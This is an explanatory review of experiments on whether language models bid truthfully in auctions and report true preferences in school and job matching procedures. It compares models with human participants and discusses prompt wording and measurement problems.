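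The newer models' plans differed from the older models' plans as much as their bids did. The main content was a formal argument that truthful bidding is dominant in 55% of GPT-5's plans, 43% of Sonnet 5's, 36% of GPT-5-mini's and 12% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. No older model exceeded 1.2%. In many of their other plans, the newer models stated without proof that a bidder should bid its value. A language model that read a sample of the plans judged that 45% of the newer models' plans explained why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% of the older models' plans.

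Shah and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini under first-price rules, where the equilibrium is to bid below one's value. It deviated from that equilibrium by only 0.08%, so it does not bid its full value in every auction.

### Reasoning or recall

GPT-5-mini's accuracy under both rules may still come from memorised textbook answers. The prompts do not name Vickrey, but they include the rule that the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which is enough to identify the auction.

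Research on other games shows that models can give the right answers to famous games without being able to solve new ones. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) studies two-player games in which a table gives the payoffs for each pair of actions. Before extra training, the model relied on memorized links between the names of well-known games and the right actions. On randomly generated games with five to seven actions per player, it found a good strategy only 2% of the time. After training on games with two or three actions per player, it succeeded on 61% of the larger games. Models can therefore learn a method that works on unfamiliar games, but a correct answer to a famous game is weak evidence that they have learned one.

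Rewording a second-price auction does not ensure that a model bids without relying on remembered strategies, since it may recognize the textbook auction in the new description. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe by removing its name and replacing X and O with B and W. The models played about as well as before, but they often worked out from the rules which game it was and could then have used strategies they remembered.

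Models can also mistake a second-price auction for another kind. Under one rewording of the second-price rule, Sonnet 5 often formally derived the first-price equilibrium and bid far below its value. This looks more like recalling a solution to a similar problem than working through the rules in the prompt. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini kept bidding truthfully under the same wording, so not all the newer models make this mistake.

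GPT-5-mini had more trouble in common-value auctions, where bidders have only noisy estimates of one shared value. Its deviation was 15% under second-price rules and 30% under first-price rules. Shah and colleagues measure these errors through profits, so the figures are not comparable with the 0.2% for private values. Each common-value figure is also based on only 30 observations. The result could mean that GPT-5-mini lacked a ready answer, but it could also reflect the harder calculation, since a bidder has to allow for the winner usually being whoever overestimated most.

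A small change to the payment rule would give a sharper test. Suppose the winner pays the second-highest bid plus a 3-dollar fee. A bidder with a value of 30 gains from winning only if the highest rival bid is below 27, so bidding 27 is the dominant strategy. A model that recites the standard advice to bid one's value will bid 30, while one that works through the argument will bid 27. The test requires no assumptions about rivals or difficult arithmetic.

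An agent that only remembers the rule "bid your value" may be good enough for someone running a standard second-price auction, since it makes the same truthful bids as an agent that works out the best bid. But if a fee, subsidy or other local rule changes the best bid, the agent that relies on memory will still bid its value and may lose money as a result.

### Efficient outcomes without truthful bids

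An auction is efficient when the item goes to the bidder who values it most. Truthful bids guarantee this in a second-price auction, but an efficient outcome does not show that the bids were truthful. If all three bidders bid 88% of their values, the one with the highest value still wins.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 sealed second-price auctions with each of two Llama models. The bidders had values of 40, 65 and 90, and the bidder with the value of 90 won every auction with both models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 90 only once and ranged from 75 to 100.

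The difference between 1 in 30 and 30 in 30 exaggerates how badly the smaller model bid, because Albayaydh and Zhao counted a bid as truthful only if it matched the value exactly. Llama 3.1's winning bids averaged 0.93 below the winner's value of 90. These errors also didn't reduce the winner's payoff. If the next-highest bid was 65, any bid from 75 to 100 would win at a price of 65 and earn 25. The two highest values were so far apart that the winner had almost no reason to bid precisely.

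Llama 4 Scout's perfect record does not show that it understood the incentive either, since the experiment used only one payment rule. The comparison does show that two models can produce identical allocations with different bidding behaviour. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that someone who monitored only efficiency would have missed the difference.

Prices can show some misreporting that doesn't affect the allocation, because the winner pays the highest losing bid. If the bidder with a value of 65 had bid 50, the outcome would still have been efficient, but the seller would have received 15 less. The truthfulness results cover only the winning bids, not the losing bids that set the price.

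In the first run of the same experiment, a measurement error made Llama 4 Scout appear less truthful than it was. The program that read its replies took the first number as the bid, but the model sometimes numbered the steps of its reasoning, so a reply that began with "1." could count as a bid of 1. After Albayaydh and Zhao changed the program to read the last number and ran the experiment again, every bid was exactly 90. Llama 3.1's results were unaffected, so the bug distorted the comparison between the models as well as the overall level of truthfulness.

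Their bargaining experiment had a similar problem. They read the transcripts of three negotiations that the program had classed as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. In one of these, the agent had agreed to a split without using the required word "ACCEPT".

Keyword searches can misclassify bidders' written plans. GPT-5 sometimes mentioned bidding below value only to reject the idea, and the keyword search by Zhu and colleagues counted this as a plan to do it. As a result, 198 of 558 plans seemed to contradict the bids that followed, although all 198 bids were within $0.50 of the bidder's value. Plans from better models may be especially likely to be misclassified this way, because these models discuss wrong answers before dismissing them.

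An experimenter who cuts a model off in the middle of a calculation and records the last number it wrote may mistake an unfinished sum for a low bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) checks for such errors by testing six small reasoning models in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. It limits how much the models can write before bidding and varies how the final bid is extracted, to separate errors caused by the procedure from errors made by the model.

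### Repeated auctions and several items

Unlike the people in Li's experiment, GPT-4o did not bid more accurately after several rounds. Shah and colleagues had it play 15 rounds and, before each new bid, showed it every earlier bid and its own past values and profits. In second-price auctions, its average deviation was 12.8% in the first five rounds and 14.5% in the last five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In first-price auctions, the average deviation stayed at 25.2%.

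An agent that bids below its value in a second-price auction can learn little from experience. If all three bidders bid 88% of their values, any one of them that switched to bidding truthfully would change its own result in only about one auction in thirteen. Over 15 rounds, a bidder might lose a single profitable auction by bidding too low, and it would notice only if it compared the price with its own value. This scarcity of feedback does not explain the lack of improvement in first-price auctions, where GPT-4o could have earned more by bidding less.

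GPT-4o did respond to incentives when Shah and colleagues simulated an eBay-style market in which bidders could raise their maximum bids over ten periods. When the auction had a fixed end, the winner made its decisive bid in the last period in 19 of 30 auctions. When late bids could extend the auction, this happened in 2 of 30. The change makes strategic sense because waiting until the end helps only if rivals have no time to respond. It also matches a well-known difference between eBay and early Amazon auctions, which may have been described in GPT-4o's training data.

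Repeating an auction can also undo the guarantee that truthful bidding is best. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) considers a chain of auctions in which agents buy the right to carry out the next step of a task. It relies on an earlier result that second-price bids are truthful in such a chain if each agent cares only about its profit from the current transaction. Whether language models meet that condition has to be tested empirically.

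The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends the second-price auction to several items. Bidders report what each combination of items is worth to them. The mechanism picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the other bidders.

Suppose Ann would pay up to 30 for a desk and chair together but nothing for either alone. Ben values the desk at 18 and Carol values the chair at 16. Ben and Carol win because their combined value of 34 is more than Ann's 30. Without Ben, Ann would win both items and get 30 in value. With him, the other bidders get only Carol's 16 in value, so Ben pays the difference of 14. Any report above 14 wins him the desk for 14, and any lower report loses it, so he can do no better than report his true value of 18.

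Truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy, but the reason is harder to see than in a single-item auction. A bidder's price depends on a comparison between two allocations, and bidders may have to value many combinations of items. A model that can reproduce the advice for single-item auctions might not apply it here.

Experiments with language models in auctions for several items have mostly studied questions other than truthful bidding. An early version of the work by Shah and colleagues, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, had GPT-4 bid on combinations of items in simultaneous, sequential and menu-based formats. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), a language model questions a simulated person about their preferences and then represents that person in the auction. The experiment measures how much communication this saves and how close the final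 allocation is to the best possible one. It does not use a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, and a good allocation would not show that the proxies had reported truthfully.

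## How the presentation of the rules changes truthfulness

An auctioneer can run a second-price auction as an ascending clock auction instead of collecting sealed bids. The price rises from zero in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder decides whether to stay or leave for good. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. If all bidders stay until the price reaches their values, the bidder with the highest value wins and pays the second-highest value, just as with truthful sealed bids. Yet both people and the older language models play more truthfully in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid one.

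### Why the clock is obviously strategy-proof

To define an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, Li compares a strategy with each possible deviation at their *earliest points of departure*. These are the decisions where the two strategies first call for different actions, and which the agent could reach by following either one. A strategy S is *obviously dominant* if, for every deviation S′ and at every such decision,

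best possible payoff from S′ ≤ worst possible payoff from S.

"Possible" covers everything the agent doesn't know or control at that point, including chance and what the others have done or will do. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever its private information. In the mechanisms discussed here, that strategy is to be truthful.

If a bidder values the item at 30 and the clock shows 20, leaving immediately earns 0. Staying with a plan to leave at 30 earns at least 0, because the bidder either wins for 30 or less or leaves without paying. Once the price reaches 30, leaving earns 0 and staying can't earn more, since any win costs at least 30. At every price, the worst result of truthful play is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

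In the sealed auction, the bidder makes a single decision, so every deviation from truthful bidding starts there. A bidder who values the item at 30 could bid 31 instead. The best result of bidding 31 is that both rivals bid 0 and the bidder gets the item for nothing, a profit of 30. The worst result of bidding 30 is to lose and earn 0. Truthful bidding is dominant, but it is not obviously dominant, because the best result of deviating is better than the worst result of bidding truthfully.

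This comparison is unfair because the truthful bid would also have won at a price of 0 against two rivals who bid 0. To see that, the bidder has to compare its own possible bids against each fixed set of rival bids, which economists call *contingent reasoning*. Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that an agent incapable of contingent reasoning can recognise as dominant. Such an agent knows which results each action can lead to, but not which results of different actions would occur against the same rival bids. It cannot tell a second-price auction from a third-price one, because in both a sealed bid either wins at a price no higher than the bid or loses and the bidder pays nothing. Bidding above value can be more profitable than bidding truthfully in a third-price auction, so this agent cannot know that 30 is its best bid.

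Few mechanisms meet the stricter standard of obvious strategy-proofness. Li shows that when a single item is sold to bidders with private values, every mechanism that meets it is essentially a version of the clock auction.

### Bids in clock auctions

Li also tested the theory on people, using three pairs of mechanisms. Both mechanisms in a pair led to the same outcomes if everyone played truthfully, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, people played the dominant strategy more often in the obviously strategy-proof version, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

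Zhu and colleagues ran the same comparison with their four older models. In the clock auction, the price rose in steps of $0.50, and the models were not told when rivals left. The table gives the average difference in dollars between bid and value, or between exit price and value for the clock auction.

| Model | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
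| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

These averages are small because the individual errors were small, not because large errors cancelled out. Losing bidders dropped out an average of $0.33 to $1.16 from their values, depending on the model, and none stayed materially past its value. The winner's limit is unknown because the auction ends when the last rival leaves. Gemini improved least, perhaps because it still left a profit margin. With a value of $34, for example, it planned to drop out at $33.50.

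Shah and colleagues compared models with people in auctions where the bidders' values had a common component. An open clock auction shows bidders when rivals leave, but a closed one does not. The figures are scaled deviations from truthful bidding.

| Bidder | Sealed bids | Open clock | Closed clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% | too few bids |
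| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | too few bids | 1.3% |

Bidding is more truthful in the clock auctions than with sealed bids in every comparison with enough data, but some of the samples are small. The Claude and Gemini clock figures rest on 46 bids each, and the missing cells had two usable bids each. Llama 3 8B produced at most eight usable bids in either clock, and GPT-5-mini never completed the procedure. Among human bidders, the closed clock's advantage is less certain than the open clock's, because it appears in 92.6% of the reconstructions that Shah and colleagues drew from published statistics, whereas the open clock's appears in all of them.

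The clock removes the need for contingent reasoning, reduces each decision to staying or leaving, and shows the price at which the decision takes effect. Zhu and colleagues cite human evidence that seeing the clock and learning when rivals leave both improve bidding, while bidding live on the clock adds no significant improvement. This is awkward for the theory, because live bidding is what makes the auction obviously strategy-proof. The models improved in the closed clock without any information about rivals, so such information can't explain that improvement. The experiments don't show which of the remaining features helped.

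### Describing a sealed auction as a clock

If models bid more truthfully because they see a clock, a designer might keep the sealed bids and change only the description. Shah and colleagues told models to treat a sealed bid as the price at which they would automatically leave a simulated clock auction. The bidder still commits to one number in advance, so the auction is no more obviously strategy-proof than before. A similar change makes people bid more truthfully.

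| Model | Deviation, standard description | Deviation, clock description | Bids within 2% of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% → 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% → 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% → 37% |

GPT-4o and Gemma clearly improved. Claude's average deviation fell slightly, but far fewer of its bids were truthful, and it went from bidding a little too much on average to bidding a little too little. Gemini got worse, with its deviation nearly doubling. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini already bid most truthfully of the three models in their main comparison, so it had the least to gain. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not the larger deviation.

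A designer therefore can't rely on the description alone to get the clock's benefit from these models. Running an actual clock takes many more decisions per auction, but it reduced GPT-4o's deviation to below 1%, compared with 6.2% with the description alone.

### Texts that improve bids and texts that worsen them

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bid and added short texts to the prompt. They tried twenty texts or rewordings, and the table shows the effects of seven. Each error is the average distance between bid and value. The starting figures differ slightly because the texts have different comparison groups. The last column gives a significance measure corrected for all twenty comparisons, with 0.05 as the usual threshold.

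| Added text | Error without it | Error with it | Corrected q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lays out the payoff cases | $3.20 | $1.29 | 0.068 |
| Explains that the bid decides whether one wins, not the price | $3.20 | $1.95 | 0.068 |
| Asks for the worst case of each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 | 0.93 |
| Asks what rivals will do | $3.16 | $3.93 | 0.027 |
| Asks what rivals expect the bidder to do | $3.16 | $3.87 | 0.36 |
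| Describes all bidders as rational, and known to be so | $3.16 | $2.13 | 0.027 |
| Assigns the bidder an aversion to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 | 0.027 |

The payoff-case text explains that a bidder who bids above the others wins and pays the second-highest bid, while a bidder who bids below them loses and pays nothing. It adds that the bid affects only whether the bidder wins, not the price a winner pays. With this text, GPT-4o's average shortfall fell from $3.28 to $0.86, Gemma's from $5.27 to $2.34 and Gemini's from $1.63 to $0.53. Claude's average barely moved because its overbids and underbids already cancelled out, but its average distance from value fell from $2.02 to $1.11.

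The safety text makes the same point without the cases: "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." A bidder who shades to protect a profit margin has overlooked this, so the improvement suggests that some of the older models' underbidding was a mistake and not a fixed habit. However, the text also describes the bid as a "maximum price", which comes close to recommending a bid equal to value, and a model could follow that hint without understanding the payment rule. Adding the safety text to a first-price auction, where its claim about payment is false, could separate the two explanations. A model that checks the text against the rules should still shade, while one that follows the hint should bid its value.

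The worst-case text is an instruction to find a bid whose worst outcome is acceptable. This is poor guidance in a sealed second-price auction. For a bidder with a value of 30, every bid from 0 to 30 has the same worst case, a profit of zero, and only higher bids can lose money. Worst-case reasoning rules out overbidding but gives no reason to prefer a bid of 30 to a bid of 20. This could explain why Claude, which often overbid, improved under this text, while GPT-4o and Gemini, which mostly underbid, got worse. Gemma also improved, however, so the explanation does not fit every model.

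All four models bid further from their values when they were asked to predict their rivals' behaviour, even though truthful bidding is best whatever rivals do. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such prompts encourage models to compete strategically when no strategy is needed. The wording may also have contributed, because the prompt ends with "Does this affect what you should do?", which implies that it does. The prompt about common rationality, which improved bids, instead includes a question about whether there is a strategy "that all rational bidders would converge on". But a hint towards truthful bidding isn't always enough, since the average error stayed the same when the models were asked whether some strategy works well regardless of rivals' bids.

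A bidder's attitude to risk also doesn't affect the best bid, but models bid lower when given a persona that would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. When the persona would pay $6 for the same toss, Claude bid an average of $8.40 above its own value. The models seem to have bid cautiously or boldly to match the persona, without checking whether risk mattered under these rules.

### How strong the statistical evidence is

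Testing twenty texts makes it easy to find an effect by chance. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Zhu and colleagues designated four comparisons as primary and judged them by uncorrected p-values. On that basis, both the payoff-case text (p = 0.017) and the safety text (p = 0.015) improved bids.

They also report p-values corrected with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank, counting from the smallest. The payoff-case text has the fifth-smallest p-value of the twenty, so its corrected value is 0.017 × 20/5 = 0.068. The safety text also gets 0.068, because under this method a smaller p-value can't have a higher corrected value than a larger one.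 Both corrected values are above the usual 5% threshold.

None of the effects in the table is significant under a stricter check that treats each of the four models as a single observation, including the three with a corrected value of 0.027. But a test with only four observations has little power. The sample is smaller than it looks because about 40% of the plans exactly duplicate another plan for the same model, text and value, though the results remained stable after the duplicates were removed.

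The evidence for the two helpful texts is stronger than it looks from the corrected values alone, because each text reduced the average error of all four models, and similar texts also reduced errors in a separate experiment on school rankings. It is much less certain whether they would help other models.

### Rankings of four schools

In that experiment, four students compete for four schools with one seat each under deferred acceptance. The prompt gives each student its true preference order, its priority at each school, and a ranking that "most applicants" supposedly favour. To report truthfully, a model only has to copy the true preference order it was given.

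The error measure is the share of school pairs that a submitted ranking puts in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs, so swapping two neighbouring schools gives an error of one-sixth, or 17%. With the standard description, the average error was 5.8% for Claude, 7.6% for Gemini, 1.0% for GPT-4o and 2.6% for Gemma. The overall average was 4.2%, or one wrong pair in every four rankings.

A text that traced what happens after each acceptance or rejection cut the average to 1.7%, and all four models improved. A shorter text, "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate," cut it to 0.2%, or about one wrong pair in eighty rankings. As with the auction text, this could reflect a better grasp of the procedure or just reassurance that an ambitious first choice is safe.

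Asking the models to plan ahead instead increased their errors. When they were asked which school the student would apply to after a first rejection, and whether this should affect the ranking, the average error rose to 7.8%, mainly because Gemma's went from 2.6% to 12.7% and GPT-4o's from 1.0% to 4.8%. Asking them to look two rejections ahead raised the average to only 5.1%. Asking what other students believed about the student's ranking raised it to 9.1%, and making the student risk-averse raised it to about 19%.

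Zhu and colleagues also tested a sequential version of the match, in which students answer questions instead of submitting rankings. Deferred acceptance doesn't always have an obviously strategy-proof version, but it does when the schools' priorities contain no cycle. A cycle would arise if one school ranked Ann above Ben above Carol while another ranked Carol above Ann. The researchers avoided cycles by giving the same two students priority over the other two at every school.

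The procedure asks a student with top priority at some remaining school whether that school is her favourite of those left. If she answers yes, she gets it immediately. If she truthfully answers no, she is sure to end up with a school she likes at least as much, so she can't gain by falsely answering yes.

*Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, May 2026), an earlier draft of the work, reported near-perfect play in this version. The recorded ranking error was zero for every model, but this measure misses many possible mistakes. When a student gets a school after one answer, there is no pair of schools to compare, so even a false answer counts as zero error.

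The September version of the paper therefore scores each decision separately. Claude made 16 errors in 194 decisions (8.2%), Gemma made 3 in 210 (1.4%), Gemini made none in 179, and GPT-4o made none in 188. These rates count wrong decisions, not wrong pairs, so they can't show whether the sequential version reduced errors.

In 13 of its 16 errors, Claude turned down its favourite school. The prompt's assurance that a school "remains available" after a no may have encouraged this, because it implied that a false no carried little risk. In fact, another student could take the school before the procedure returned to the student who had turned it down.

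### Better choices without better explanations

The safety text improved bids without detectably changing the reasons in the plans, while the worst-case text changed the plans but had no clear effect on bids. Other texts produced the same mismatch. Bids improved with the payoff-case text, but the share of plans mentioning the second price barely changed, from 33.0% to 32.7%. An instruction to eliminate dominated bids raised the share of plans using dominance language from zero to 20.5%, with no clear effect on bids.

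When a prompt detectably changed both the wording of the agents' plans and their bids, the bids got worse. Asking agents about their rivals raised the share of plans that mentioned rivals from 28% to 43%, and giving them an aversion to risk raised the share that mentioned risk from 29% to 99%. Some of these increases came from agents repeating the prompt's words.

Zhu and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in bids could have come through the kinds of understanding they measured in the plans. For the safety text, their best estimate is close to zero and the upper limit is 35%. The upper limit for the payoff-case text is 15%. These limits depend on the statistical method's assumptions and apply only to understanding that the models expressed in writing.

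The clock auctions give weaker evidence of the same gap. A strict keyword search found the rule "stay while the price is below your value" in 34% to 85% of plans, depending on the model. Claude exited an average of $0.27 from its value when its plan contained the rule and $0.43 when it did not, both less than one step of the clock. But a language model that read the plans found the rule in nearly all of them, so few bidders may have followed it without stating it.

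### A restatement that misled a stronger model

Newer models' average error was already about $0.03, so the helpful texts could reduce it only a little. But one rewording caused large errors. It replaced the usual description of the payment rule with a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by any other player. A bidder who exceeds this price wins and pays it. The rule is unchanged, because when a bidder wins, the highest rival bid is the second-highest bid overall.

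This way of describing the auction comes from research on making strategy-proofness easier for people to see, but it has not reliably changed how people bid. It had no detectable effect on the four older models either. But Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid its exact values, was off by an average of $8.70 under this description. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini kept bidding their values.

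Sonnet 5's plans show that it took its bids from the first-price equilibrium, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. It derived this equilibrium in 145 plans, mostly under this rewording. Bidding this way in every auction would produce an average error of about $8.20, close to what Zhu and colleagues observed. The rewording removed the phrase "second-highest bid", which may have led Sonnet 5 to the right textbook answer.

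Against two truthful rivals, a bidder with a value of 30 earns about 3.75 on average by bidding 30 but only 2.78 by bidding 20, so the mistake costs it about a quarter of its profit. Across all the sealed second-price auctions, Sonnet 5 bid less truthfully when its plan contained a formal derivation. Its bids then missed its values by an average of $1.55, compared with zero when the plan had no derivation.

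## Preference rankings in matching procedures

In the school rankings that Zhu and colleagues collected, a model could always do as well as possible by copying the preference order in its prompt. A better test includes procedures in which copying is a mistake. Hoshino and colleagues gave models the same preferences under five matching procedures, only three of which are strategy-proof for applicants.

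### Five procedures in one market

One of the markets from the experiment shows how the procedures differ. Five applicants compete for places at five companies, each with one place. The table lists each applicant's true ranking, best first, and each company's priority order, highest first.

| Applicant | True ranking | Company | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 | 1 | E, D, A, B, C |
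| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | E, B, C, D, A |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3 | B, C, D, E, A |
| D | 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 | 4 | D, A, C, E, B |
| E | 3, 4, 1, 5, 2 | 5 | A, C, B, E, D |

In deferred acceptance, companies hold applicants provisionally until the rejections stop, and applicants can't gain by lying.

*Random serial dictatorship* ignores the companies' priorities. A lottery puts the applicants in order, and each in turn gets the highest company on its list that is still available. An applicant can't get a better match by submitting a false list, and may get a worse one.

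*Top trading cycles* lets applicants trade their priorities. Every applicant points to its favourite company, and every company points to the applicant with the highest priority there. When the pointers form a loop, each applicant in the loop gets the company it points to and leaves. The others then point again. In this market, E has top priority at company 1 but wants company 3, while B has top priority at company 3 but wants company 1, so the two swap. Reporting true preferences is optimal because a chain of pointers that leads to an applicant stays in place until that applicant leaves, so the applicant loses nothing by trying for its favourite first.

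The Boston procedure works like deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final. Chen and Sonmez (2006) list Denver, Minneapolis and Seattle among the cities that used it or a variant. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) suggest that it is popular because it maximises the number of students who get their reported first choice. That number can be high partly because some students report a safer first choice than their real one.

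*Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* runs ordinary deferred acceptance, then looks for any applicant who temporarily held a place at a company, kept someone else out, and later lost the place. It removes that company from the applicant's list and reruns deferred acceptance, repeating until no such cases remain. In this market, A briefly takes company 1 from B. B then displaces C at company 2, C displaces D at company 3, and D takes company 1 from A. Removing company 1 from A's list prevents this chain. A still ends up at company 5, while B, C and D each move up one choice.

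If all five applicants tell the truth, they get these choices (the result of random serial dictatorship depends on the lottery):

| Applicant | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Boston | Top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4th | 4th | 4th | 4th |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| C | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| D | 3rd | 2nd | 5th | 5th |
| E | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1st |

### How a false ranking can pay

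Under the Boston procedure, D gets its last choice if it reports its true ranking. A, C and D all apply to company 2 first, and C gets it. In the same round, B takes company 1 and E takes company 3. Only companies 4 and 5 are left, and A has priority over D at company 5, so D gets company 4. If D had ranked company 3 first, it would have beaten E there and got its second choice. The same lie would not help D under deferred acceptance, where it gets company 1 either way.

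A can also gain by ranking company 1 first, which takes it from B. If A and D both lie, B gets its last choice instead of its first, even though it reported its true ranking.

Lying can also help an applicant under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, but helpful lies are much harder to find. If E reports its true ranking, it gets company 4, its second choice. If E moves company 2, its last choice, up to second place on its list, it gets company 3, its first choice. The false application to company 2 changes the chain of rejections, and the procedure eventually removes companies 2 and 3 from C's list. C then goes to company 4 and D to company 2, which leaves nobody who can beat E at company 3. Working this out requires running deferred acceptance three times. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the same list would leave E with company 2.

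### How often the models told the truth

GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the applicants. Hoshino and colleagues showed each applicant everyone's preferences, the companies' priorities and the steps of the procedure, because full information makes profitable lies easiest to find. The prompts did not name the procedures or mention whether telling the truth was the best strategy. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

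The experiment had 100 trials for each combination of model, procedure, market and wording, with the market described as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries. This produced 15,000 rankings per procedure, but from only five sets of preferences. A ranking counted as truthful only if all five positions matched the true preferences.

| Procedure | Is truth optimal? | Truthful rankings, models | Truthful rankings, people |
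|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Gemini mostly 70–90% | 87–96% in one experiment |
| Efficiency-adjusted | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Boston | No | by far the lowest | lower than in deferred acceptance |

For deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted form, the researchers averaged the models' results over two markets from an experiment with people, and they reused that experiment's instructions. The other comparisons with people are less direct because the instructions differed.

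The drop in truthfulness under the Boston procedure shows that models don't just copy the list in the prompt. The survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) reports that in nearly all experiments with people, they also rank less truthfully under this procedure than under deferred acceptance or top trading cycles.

Strategy-proofness predicts truthfulness less well in the rest of the table. Gemini often misreported its preferences in top trading cycles, although it could not gain by doing so, and was generally less truthful there than in the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where misreporting can help. GPT-5.2 was more truthful in top trading cycles than in the efficiency-adjusted procedure.

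The efficiency-adjusted results are hard to explain by incentives. In three of the five markets, no applicant can gain by lying under this procedure if the others are honest. Yet the models were less truthful than in deferred acceptance in nearly every combination of model, market and wording, including in those three markets. If the models were responding to real opportunities to gain, the difference should have appeared mainly in the other two markets.

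In one of the three markets, all five applicants have different first choices, so everyone who tells the truth gets its favourite under any of the procedures. In that market, GPT-5.2 was about as truthful under top trading cycles as under deferred acceptance. Hoshino and colleagues report no such exception for Gemini, which apparently rearranged its list even when nobody was competing for its first choice.

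The prompt that the paper gives for deferred acceptance is identical to the one for the efficiency-adjusted procedure, including that procedure's second stage. The paper probably reproduces the wrong text, because the models' truthfulness would not have differed so consistently between the two procedures if the prompts had been the same. The exact wording of the deferred-acceptance prompt is therefore unknown.

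### How solid the comparison with people is

The human figures of 55% and 70% come from a single experiment, and other experiments have found very different rates. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) had 324 parents rank seven schools, with £55 for a parent who got their top choice. Only 26% ranked truthfully in deferred acceptance and 29% in its efficiency-adjusted form, although 88% of all participants had passed a quiz on the rules. In their review of earlier studies of deferred acceptance, the share of participants who ranked truthfully ranges from 16% to more than 90%.

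The two models were therefore more truthful in deferred acceptance than people were in most experiments, but a single number can't summarize the difference. Hoshino and colleagues also stress that the models were more truthful in deferred acceptance than in the efficiency-adjusted version, while the opposite was true of people. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because Freer and colleagues found no significant difference in parents' truthfulness between the two procedures.

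### Which misreports helped the agent

To find out whether the misreports were strategic, Hoshino and colleagues compared the place each applicant got with the place it would have got if all five had told the truth. This analysis covered three markets and was not part of the registered plan.

Under the Boston procedure, applicants that misreported usually did at least as well as in the honest baseline, and often better. The clearest cases are A and D in the market above, and E in another market. In each market, these are the only applicants who miss their first choice when everyone is honest, and the only ones who can gain from lying if the rest are honest. This is good evidence that the models chose many of these lies to get a better match. If they had lied out of a general suspicion of the procedure, applicants who get their first choice under honest reporting would have misreported as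 often as those who don't.

Models that misreported their preferences in the efficiency-adjusted procedure rarely gained and often got a worse place, even in the two markets where a lie can succeed. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models misunderstood the rules or understood them and then reasoned too cleverly. Applicant E's example suggests that either could easily happen, because the profitable lie looks absurd and a small mistake in following the rejections can leave the applicant with its last choice.

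Some people seem to have the same problem. Freer and colleagues found that participants with higher scores on a reasoning test misreported their preferences more under every procedure. These participants still got slightly better schools than the others under deferred acceptance, but tended to get worse ones under the efficiency-adjusted version. The second result is statistically uncertain.

Comparison with the honest baseline does not isolate the effect of an applicant's own report, because its place also depends on the other applicants' lies. Under the Boston procedure, B can fall from its first choice to its last without changing its report, and a misreporting applicant may likewise gain or lose because of somebody else. A cleaner comparison would replay each trial with the misreporting applicant's true ranking and the rankings the others actually submitted, so that any change in its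 place would be due to its own report.

Harmless and harmful misreports also have different consequences for the rest of the market. Freer and colleagues found that most misreports in deferred acceptance left the participant's assignment unchanged. In every condition, at least 86% of the models' matches in deferred acceptance were *stable*, meaning that no applicant and company both preferred each other to their assigned matches. Misreports did more damage in top trading cycles. With truthful rankings, this procedure always produces an *efficient* result, meaning that nobody can get a better place without somebody else getting a worse one, but in some conditions fewer than half of the models' matches were efficient.

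### The same market with jobs instead of schools

Those conditions all used the job-market wording. Changing "student" and "high school" to "job seeker" and "company" doesn't change the preferences, the rules or the best report. But truthful rankings were about 4 percentage points less common in the job version than in either the high-school or the nursery version. The drop came mainly from GPT-5.2 in deferred acceptance, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, so the effect there was larger than the average suggests.

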